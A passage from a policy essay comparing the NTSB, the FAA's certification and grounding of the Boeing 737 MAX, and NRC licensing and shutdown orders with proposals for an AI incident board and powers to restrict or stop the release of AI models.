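The board had also warned more generally, for decades, that pilots cannot reliably avoid other aircraft by looking out of the window. It wanted more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and warns the pilot about nearby traffic. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA rejected one such recommendation and wrote that current requirements "continue to adequately address the needs of aviation safety". That recommendation came out of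 an earlier collision between sightseeing planes in Alaska and dealt with air tours and similar flights, so accepting it would not have put the equipment in the American Airlines jet.

The specific warnings about Route 4 came from controllers and from the FAA's own data, and the board made its recommendation about the route only after people had died. An accident investigator is badly placed to catch a hazard that has produced only near misses, unless someone is required to report them to it.

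According to Homendy, the FAA also failed "on numerous occasions" to give the board information it had asked for, even after agreeing to, or gave incomplete answers. A subpoena is awkward to use against another part of the same government, but the board was able to publish its complaint and did so.

### After the final report

The board now wants ADS-B In on every aircraft that flies in busy airspace. Its simulation suggests that with ADS-B In, the jet's crew would have received a first warning 59 seconds before the collision, including the helicopter's direction and distance. The equipment they had gave only a "traffic, traffic" alert, about 19 seconds before the collision.

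In September 2026 the board rated the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 recommendations as unacceptable, partly because the agency had not committed to requiring ADS-B In. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*, reports that the FAA's administrator believed the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The FAA had ordered controllers to keep planes and helicopters apart and reviewed helicopter routes in several cities.

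Congress had two competing bills. The Senate passed one unanimously in December 2025, but it then fell one vote short of the two-thirds required under a fast-track procedure in the House. The House passed its own bill by 396 to 10 in April 2026. After the board objected that an early draft of the House bill would leave out many of its recommendations, the sponsors revised the bill with the board's technical help. In July the board was still pressing Congress to reconcile the two bills (Ryan 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In November the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned of continuing safety risks at the airport and called for stronger oversight (Ryan 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

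The FAA closed a helicopter route in three days, but twenty months after the crash it had not committed to new equipment that would cost aircraft owners money. If AI companies treated an investigator's advice the same way, they might quickly disable a faulty feature but argue for years about an expensive change to how they train or release models.

### Proposals for an AI accident board

US senators paid this model little attention when they began discussing AI regulation in 2023, and OODA Loop expressed surprise in *Is it time for an AI NTSB?* (2023) at how rarely anyone mentioned it. Several groups have since taken up the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency that would investigate significant AI incidents, find the root cause and recommend changes. In 2026 the Aspen Policy Academy published a framework for state investigations, designed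 for Utah and described in StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) goes beyond the NTSB model. It would require developers to report incidents that threaten national security, and would let a government agency require them to improve their security and safety procedures.

One argument for such a board is that the US government has no systematic way to learn about AI failures. A supporter of federal incident reporting, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, says the government typically finds out about them when journalists write about them. Another argument is that if severe AI incidents are inevitable, someone should be ready to learn from them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose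 AI* (2025) infers that they are inevitable over time by applying normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will eventually fail badly however carefully people run them.

US regulations define an aircraft accident fairly precisely, by death, serious injury or substantial damage during a flight. AI has no equivalent definition. Existing AI incident databases are voluntary and use different definitions, as *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary reporting hub that would start with the OECD's definitions of an AI "incident" and an AI "hazard" and cover both confirmed harms and situations likely to cause harm. That scope seems reasonable for a database but would give an investigator too many cases. A board could collect reports broadly and investigate only the worst cases. The NTSB already has some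 of this discretion outside aviation, where it can choose to investigate an accident it judges catastrophic or part of a recurring problem.

After a plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders that regulations require. After an AI incident, most of the evidence may be on the developer's servers, and the developer may have deleted or changed it before anyone asks for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what companies should keep and report, including the exact version of the model, its settings and a log of changes. It also proposes giving investigators secure access to the model itself after severe incidents. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a similar recommendation for statutory access to incident data. These duties would have to apply before an incident, because investigators cannot subpoena records that were never kept. A board modelled on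 the NTSB could not impose them itself, so a legislature or regulator would have to.

An AI system's failure may not recur when investigators run the same model on the same task. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the websites and other software that some systems use may have changed by the next day. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends recording the random seeds, the numbers from which software generates its random choices, so that investigators can reconstruct a run. They could also run the task thousands of times and measure how often the model fails. Air crash investigators likewise reconstruct a crash from records rather than repeat it, and they test explanations in simulators, as the NTSB did when it simulated different warning equipment for the Potomac flight.

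The comparison with aviation is limited because engineers understand the physics of flight well enough to trust a simulation, whereas nobody can yet reliably explain why a large model took a particular action. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". Early reports from an AI board might establish what happened and which safeguards failed without explaining the model's behaviour. They would still be useful, since many of the Potomac recommendations concerned procedures, staffing and data rather than machines.

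The party system may be harder to copy for AI than its supporters assume. A crash investigation brings in an airline, several manufacturers, unions and the FAA, and each can catch the others' mistakes. An AI incident might involve only one developer and a customer who knows far less about the system. A board could invite engineers from rival companies, but the developer would reasonably object to showing them its model. Independent researchers would be easier to admit, though the board would have to pay them or find someone else to do so.

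Suppose the developer in the power-grid case releases its model and someone uses it to cause a blackout. Under the American arrangement, the FBI would lead the investigation because the blackout was a crime, and it would concentrate on catching the attacker. An AI board would need its own statutory right to investigate why the model helped and why the safeguards failed, or it would lose many of the most important cases.

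During the ten days before the release, the board would have no accident to investigate. If it had already examined incidents involving similar models, the evaluator and the developer could at least use published evidence to argue about whether such help makes a difference to attackers.

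## Aircraft certification and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which received most of the recommendations after the Potomac collision, has powers that the accident investigators lack. It must approve the design of any new airliner before the aircraft can enter service in the United States, and it can ground a whole fleet within hours. In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a flaw in its flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, when dozens of other countries had already acted.

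### From design approval to first flight

The FAA approves an aircraft in stages. A type certificate approves the design of a model. A production certificate lets the manufacturer build copies of that design under an FAA-accepted quality system. Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. At every stage, the manufacturer has to show that it complies with the rules.

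A manufacturer that modifies an old model can ask for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. Much of the earlier approval carries over, and the FAA concentrates on what has changed. Boeing took this route with the MAX, the twelfth derivative of a jet that the FAA first certified in 1967. It was cheaper, and airlines could move their 737 pilots to the MAX with little retraining. But the depth of the FAA's review then depended partly on which features Boeing presented as new.

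### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has delegated part of this checking to manufacturers' own staff for more than fifty years. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, created in 2005, a company such as Boeing pays a unit of its own employees to check and approve its designs on the FAA's behalf. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wrote that report after an 18-month investigation.

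The FAA intended to delegate routine, well-understood tasks and keep the novel and safety-critical ones for its own engineers. In 2013 it delegated only 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee about 1,500 Boeing representatives.

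In a 2016 Boeing survey of those representatives, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned the agency in February 2017 that auditing a design after Boeing had approved it was unlikely to reveal unsafe features. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

### How the flight-control software grew

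The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how it handled in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS relied on only one, so a faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down in normal flight.

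In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

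In 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to present MCAS. According to the minutes, they were concerned about a "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasized that it was new. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and a Boeing representative acting for the FAA agreed. If the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each of the 200 MAX aircraft the airline had ordered.

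Boeing told the committee that it never hid MCAS and its staff had repeatedly identified it to regulators as a "new" system. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system's existence. But an FAA engineer could easily know the system's name without knowing what the software could do, especially after it had changed.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees at a time. The new one also worked at low speed and could move it by 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the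 first crash.

FAA staff who took part in flight tests had heard about the changes to the MCAS software, but the engineers responsible for certification had not, Courthouse News reported, citing a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing failed to submit certification documents that described the software's greater power to lower the nose. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special review, which would likely have exposed the danger. The panel made this judgment in hindsight, but its members knew how such reviews work.

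Boeing's own experts came closer to finding the flaw. In 2015, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and about the software repeatedly counteracting the pilot. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and no rule required the representatives to pass them on to the FAA.

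### The months between the crashes

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died.

Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to a false sensor reading. The agency had deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft, so the directive did not mention the system. In December FAA staff estimated that without a software fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software.

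Its managers may have thought the risk was tolerable for a few months because it was spread over decades and a much larger future fleet. But any such estimate depends on how well pilots will cope, and Boeing still hadn't shown the FAA the ten-second result from 2012.

On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died.

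### The grounding order of 13 March 2019

China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA told other regulators that day that it was supporting the Ethiopian investigation (*Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community*, 2019), but it let the aircraft keep flying. By 13 March the EU's aviation regulator and at least 42 other countries had grounded the MAX, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. Until then the FAA had publicly reaffirmed that the aircraft was safe, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

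Boeing recommended a temporary worldwide suspension on 13 March, according to AIN (2019), though it said it had "full confidence" in the aircraft. President Trump announced the grounding that afternoon, and the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, signed the order. Because the president, Boeing and many foreign regulators all supported grounding the aircraft, it is hard to tell how far the decision was the FAA's own.

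The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relies on a statute that lets the administrator, after determining that an air safety emergency exists, issue orders that take effect immediately. The order banned American airlines from flying the two MAX models, and everyone else from flying them in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, but the ban would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

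This trigger is easy to meet because the statute requires only the administrator's determination. The FAA had the same power after the first crash. Elwell justified the order with new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking data, which showed similarities between the two flights. Many foreign regulators had acted before that evidence was available, treating two crashes of a new aircraft in five months as reason enough. The inspector general later reported that some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the aircraft sooner, while officials preferred to wait for better data. The agency in effect waited for evidence that the MAX was dangerous before grounding it, although it requires manufacturers to prove that a design is safe before approving it.

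### Twenty months of conditions

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020. Under its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, an existing MAX could fly again only after it had received the corrections set out in an airworthiness directive, a binding order to repair an aircraft. Airlines also had to complete new pilot training and maintenance.

The first three safety issues in the FAA's summary of its review were MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated activation and its power over the stabilizer. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once per event. It also leaves the pilots enough control to pull the nose back up.

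While the MAX was grounded, delay was expensive for Boeing, so the company again had a strong reason to satisfy the FAA. The review found further safety problems, though many people had expected a quick software fix. But investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that even during the grounding Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

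The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. It handed part of that work back only in September 2025.

### The investigators' findings and the 2020 act

The House committee's staff blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture. They cited cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing over the agency's own experts, on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Two senior Republicans on the committee, quoted in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves & Graves Statement*, stressed that the FAA had followed the certification process then in place.

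The inspector general agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process. But according to DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, limitations in that process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and Boeing's delegation arrangements did not give its representatives enough independence. If so, following the existing process more strictly would not have been enough to catch the flaw.

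In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to a critical design feature before delegating work on that feature.

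The act also allows larger fines for putting undue pressure on these employees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Earlier fines were small. In early 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million, roughly the discount it would have owed Southwest on one aircraft, to settle two cases that included such allegations.

An expert panel required by the act made 53 recommendations in February 2024, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone. The FAA records in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it accepted all 53.

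The act gave manufacturers two years before new certifications would require a modern system for alerting crews to faults. The largest MAX, the MAX 10, missed that deadline, and in December 2022 Congress waived the requirement on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, which triggered the requirement to make those improvements, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. DOT OIG still lists as open its recommendation that the FAA update the rule on modified designs.

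### The door plug and the production cap

Minutes after an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024, its door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out. Nobody died. NTSB investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and let them return within three weeks, each after an inspection. It acted much faster than in 2018, though a hole in the side of an aircraft is easier to diagnose than a software fault.

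This time the failure was in production, and the FAA responded by barring Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month until it improved its quality control. The cap let airlines keep flying the aircraft they had, while Boeing lost potential sales until it satisfied the agency. The cap probably constrained Boeing less in 2024 than it appeared to, because factory problems and a strike kept output below 38 a month for most of the year.

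The FAA raised the limit on 737 production to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025. Boeing has since been testing a rate of 47 and is cautious about going to 52, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that in November 2026 Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line and speed up production. Nearly three years after the door plug failed, the FAA was still using its power to approve faster production to influence how Boeing ran its factories.

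### Whether the FAA could do without delegation

Elwell told senators in March 2019 that without delegation the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. In January 2020, a committee of outside experts appointed by the transportation secretary argued for keeping delegation. According to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*, the committee opposed any move to "systematically dismantle" a system that had contributed to the world's safest aviation.

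The safety record gives this argument some support. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while making more than ten million flights a year. But that figure covers only American airlines, so it leaves out the Lion Air crash, which involved an aircraft the FAA had certified.

Boeing's representatives noticed both that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could activate repeatedly, which supports the other usual argument for delegation, that the company knows its product best. But that information did not leave the company. The FAA had relied on Boeing to point out which changes were significant, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). Expertise is therefore a good reason to let company staff run the tests, but a poor reason to let the company decide which results the regulator sees. A regulator needs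 far fewer people to question test results than to produce them, though 24 engineers for 1,500 representatives was probably too few even for that.

### AI developers who test their own models

Frontier AI developers test their own models, much as Boeing tested MCAS, but in most cases no regulator has delegated the testing to them or could take it back. The case for relying on company expertise is at least as strong in AI as in aviation, because the developers have the unreleased models, the computing power and many of the best-qualified staff, and they will probably keep testing their own models under any law.

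Legislators could still require the staff who test an AI model for dangerous abilities to report alarming results directly to a regulator, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. Boeing's representatives broke no rule when they kept a "catastrophic" test result from the FAA. In the power-grid dispute, someone on the developer's safety team may privately agree with the outside evaluator but have little reason to speak up.

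Developers may also change a model after outsiders have assessed it. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful after first describing it to the FAA, and an AI developer can likewise train a model further or connect it to new tools between evaluation and release. A developer could also present a far more capable model as a minor update to avoid a full review. Requiring developers to report changes in what a model can do, whatever they call the new version, would make this harder.

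Evaluators hired by an AI developer are somewhat more independent than Boeing's representatives because they can have other clients, but they also have a reason to please the developer. The 2020 act gives the FAA a say in who acts on its behalf at Boeing. An AI regulator could go further by choosing the evaluators itself and receiving their findings when the developer does.

With an emergency power like the FAA's, a regulator could stop the disputed release within the ten days, and an appeal alone would not suspend the order. But the FAA used its power only after a second crash. An unreleased model has not yet harmed anyone, so a regulator that insisted on similar evidence would let the release go ahead.

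Officials might be more willing to impose a partial restriction, like the cap on Boeing's production, while the dispute continues. Halving the number of new aircraft roughly halves the number of people exposed to a fault in them, but a single malicious customer with access to an AI model could be enough to cause a blackout. A partial restriction on AI would therefore need to control which customers get access, as well as how many.

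## Licensing and shutdown orders at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Nobody in the United States may run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The agency keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down immediately, even before an accident. In its first 28 years, however, it ordered only one operating plant to shut down, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). In 2001 its staff drafted a second such order, for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the agency let the plant run for another seven weeks. When the owner inspected the reactor, it found that acid had eaten through six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

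### Separating the regulator from the promoter

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety, two jobs that soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they didn't know enough to be confident that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC let construction begin anyway and withheld the report from the public. Congress responded the next year by making the committee a statutory body and requiring its reports on licence applications to be made public.

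NRC's *Our History* describes growing complaints during the 1960s that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor design and the siting of plants were too weak. By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to give the two jobs to different agencies. The supporters presumably saw that a regulator with a stake in selling reactors would struggle to reassure the public about them. President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC that October, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two agencies that inherited its work. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and promotion went to an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. (Japan left both jobs with one ministry until after the Fukushima accident of 2011.)

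### How a reactor gets a licence

The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for civilian nuclear facilities and lets the NRC set whatever safety standards it "may deem necessary or desirable", as NRC's *Governing Legislation* puts it. Traditionally, a company needed a construction permit first and an operating licence later. The company submits a long analysis of how the reactor could fail and what the consequences would be. NRC engineers question the analysis, often for years, and opponents can ask for a hearing before administrative judges. The company must show "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public.

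The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cannot veto a licence, but its report goes into the public record, so the public can see when commissioners ignore a warning. Its questions also carry more weight than those of Britain's climate advisers because it advises a body with the power to approve licences. An applicant who cannot answer the committee's questions may wait longer for approval.

Under the two-step system, a company could spend billions on a plant that never ran. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost $5.5 billion. In April 1989 the NRC was about to vote on its full-power licence, but the owner was close to selling the plant to New York State for one dollar so the state could dismantle it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's staff considered the reactor safe, but the state and county governments opposed it and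 had refused to take part in evacuation planning. That year the NRC introduced a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction starts.

Once a reactor is running, the NRC's resident inspectors work at the plant full time, and specialists visit from its regional offices. Plant staff may write several thousand reports a year about equipment and conditions, according to GAO, so inspectors see only a sample and concentrate on what the NRC considers most important for safety. For much of the rest, the agency relies on the operator, which has a legal duty to give it complete and accurate information. This is delegated assurance, much like the FAA's arrangement with Boeing, though the NRC has its own employees on site.

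### An order that takes effect at once

Under the NRC regulation *§ 2.202 Orders* (eCFR), the agency can issue an order to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The order can rest on "potentially hazardous conditions", so the agency doesn't have to prove a violation first. The company normally has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing before the order takes effect, but the order applies immediately if the NRC finds that public health or safety requires it.

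The company can then ask a presiding officer inside the agency to lift the order's immediate effect, but it must present evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff have five days to respond and must persuade the officer that they have "adequate evidence", a standard similar to the probable cause that American police need for an arrest. The officer cannot suspend the order in the meantime. Even if the officer rules for the company, the order stays in force until the commissioners have considered the ruling.

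An AI regulator with this power could stop the release in the power-grid case before an attack, but only if it had reasonable evidence that the model was dangerous.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down. The company had 36 hours to stop one of the two reactors, and the other was already off for refuelling, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Investigators had found that operators had slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known. At least twice, three of the four people running the plant were asleep at the same time.

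Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director, issued the order because the company had failed to control its staff. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) quotes the order as saying that the NRC therefore "lacks reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. Stello considered continued operation an immediate threat for this reason, though he didn't predict an accident. The plant had to stay shut until the company could show that it had changed.

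That took two years. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to allow a restart, and the second reactor did not run again until December. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for modifications and replacement power. The accompanying fine, a record at the time, was $1.25 million. Losing permission to operate costs a company far more than any fine the NRC could impose, because the company earns its money by operating.

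Peach Bottom was also an unusually easy case. Anyone could understand the evidence without knowing engineering, and nobody could defend what the operators had done. The NRC was much gentler in 2007, when it heard that security guards at the same plant were sleeping on duty. It wrote to the owner, who replied that the guards were attentive, and in August NRC inspectors reached the same conclusion. In September a television station broadcast a guard's videos of his colleagues asleep. The NRC neither closed the plant nor fined the owner. Lochbaum, a longtime critic of the agency, considers the two responses inconsistent. A sleeping reactor operator is a more direct danger than a sleeping guard, so some difference was justified, but the NRC was naive to ask the owner whether the allegation was true.

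### The order that the NRC drafted for Davis-Besse

In spring 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in metal tubes that passed through the lid of a reactor. If such a tube broke off, cooling water would pour out through the hole. On 3 August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. A thorough inspection required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

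All six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September the NRC's staff judged that the plant met only one of five safety principles. On 21 November they sent the commissioners a draft shutdown order.

A week or so later the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. FirstEnergy replied the next day, offering to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a tube broke. The NRC accepted the offer within days. One NRC official thought measures like these were "window dressing". The staff thought the assigned operator would reduce the risk, but they learned after approving the delay that the operator would also have other duties.

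The NRC had also calculated the risk. Its staff put the chance that a cracked tube would cause a serious loss of cooling water at about 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy estimated that such a loss would have about a 1 in 370 chance of damaging the reactor core. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 per year, which the NRC converted to roughly 1 in 200,000 for the seven extra weeks. This was about ten times the limit that NRC guidance suggested for relaxing a plant's operating rules, which was 1 in 2 million. NRC officials defended the figure, saying that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low, since it ignored corrosion, and too uncertain to be of much use.

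FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on schedule. In March 2002 its workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid deposits from the lid and found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acid from leaking cooling water had dissolved the steel, leaving only a lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick, which wasn't designed to hold the pressure. The lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. The NRC later estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that it could have held for another 2 to 13 months.

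The acid had been corroding the lid for at least four years while NRC inspectors were on site. A resident inspector had seen evidence of rust and acid deposits on the lid in 2000, but the inspectors didn't know what these could mean and did not fully report them. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Access to a plant is only useful if inspectors know what to look for, and the same would be true of evaluators inside an AI laboratory.

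### Cost, proof and the inspector general's report

In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported that the agency had let the plant keep running in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), quoted and disputed the findings in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. One of the NRC's official goals at the time was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated.

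The inspector general also concluded that the agency had informally begun to require "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant. At Peach Bottom, a lack of reasonable assurance of safety had been enough for Stello to order a shutdown. GAO called the new standard a Catch-22, because the NRC could not prove that the tubes were leaking without the inspection, and the inspection required a shutdown.

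Meserve replied that the NRC's experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern in running until February. The cracks turned out to be the size and type they had predicted. He wrote that it was unfair to judge the decision by later discoveries, because nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion. He also denied that the NRC required absolute proof, and insisted that it would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified the delay. But the inspector general reported that the official in charge of reactor regulation had said he never intended to issue it. GAO could not settle whether cost drove the decision because the NRC had kept no proper record of its deliberations. The NRC sent FirstEnergy a written explanation a year late.

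Meserve was right that the delay did not cause the cavity, and most of the blame belongs to the earlier years of poor oversight. His defence of the decision to allow the delay is weaker. The NRC wanted an early inspection because it didn't know the lid's condition, and being right about the cracks did not make the lid safe. Its own regulation allowed an order based on a potential hazard, so the staff probably demanded proof out of caution, not because the law required it. GAO recommended written guidance on when to shut down a plant, but the NRC said it already had enough guidance.

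FirstEnergy had resisted losing a few months of scheduled operation. The two-year closure that followed cost about $640 million, and the company paid another $28 million under a settlement with the Justice Department, according to the NRC.

In the power-grid case, the developer's release date could influence a regulator much as the refuelling date influenced the NRC. The developer might offer extra monitoring or a shorter delay, and officials who wanted to avoid a fight would be tempted to accept. Before agreeing, they should at least check that the offer reduces the risk and write down why. A similar Catch-22 could arise if the regulator won't delay the release without proof that the model helps attackers, but the evaluator needs another month of testing to get that proof.

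### Did licensing stifle the industry?

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), which accused the NRC of stifling nuclear power. According to the order, the United States approved the construction of 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of the reactors the NRC has approved since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for billing applicants by the hour and for guarding against "the most remote risks" while ignoring the harm from other energy sources, such as air pollution.

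The count is accurate but easy to misread because it goes by the date each reactor was approved for construction. The NRC issued operating licences to dozens of the 133 reactors in the 1980s and 1990s. Utilities had also begun cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose.

Construction seems to have been a larger obstacle than licensing for the two newer reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC took about four years to license them, from 2008 to 2012. They were finished in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a total cost of more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Two reactors of the same design in South Carolina also got their licences in 2012, but their owners abandoned them five years later after spending about $9 billion.

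Licensing is a heavier burden for a new company. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for design approval. The NRC took about six years, from the end of 2016 to January 2023, to formally certify the design. Ten months later NuScale and its first customer, a group of utilities in the western United States, cancelled their project because the expected price of its electricity had risen and too few utilities had signed up. So even this example doesn't show that faster licensing would have produced a working plant.

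Still, completed reviews don't show the full burden of regulation. Safety rules also make construction slower and more expensive, especially when they change partway through, and nobody can count the companies that regulation deterred from applying. The complaint that hourly billing rewards slow reviews is less convincing. The NRC has to recover most of its budget from the industry, but Congress sets that budget, so a slow review raises the applicant's bill without giving the agency more to spend.

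Licensing delays would be a bigger problem for AI. Executive Order 14300 sets a limit of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor application, which is quick by nuclear standards, but AI developers now replace their best models within months. A licence that took 18 months would often arrive after the model was obsolete.

### The British safety case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also licenses nuclear sites and can direct an operator to shut down a plant. It differs from the NRC mainly in who decides how to demonstrate safety. American rules specify many requirements in detail, though applicants also submit their own analyses. In Britain the operator must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe and that the operator has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The ONR's specialists then look for weaknesses in it.

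At Hunterston B in Scotland, the operator EDF found in 2018 that one reactor's graphite core had more than the 350 cracks its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation accepted a new case for running it with more cracks. Unlike the Davis-Besse reactor, it was already off when the safety question arose, so it remained off while the answer was uncertain.

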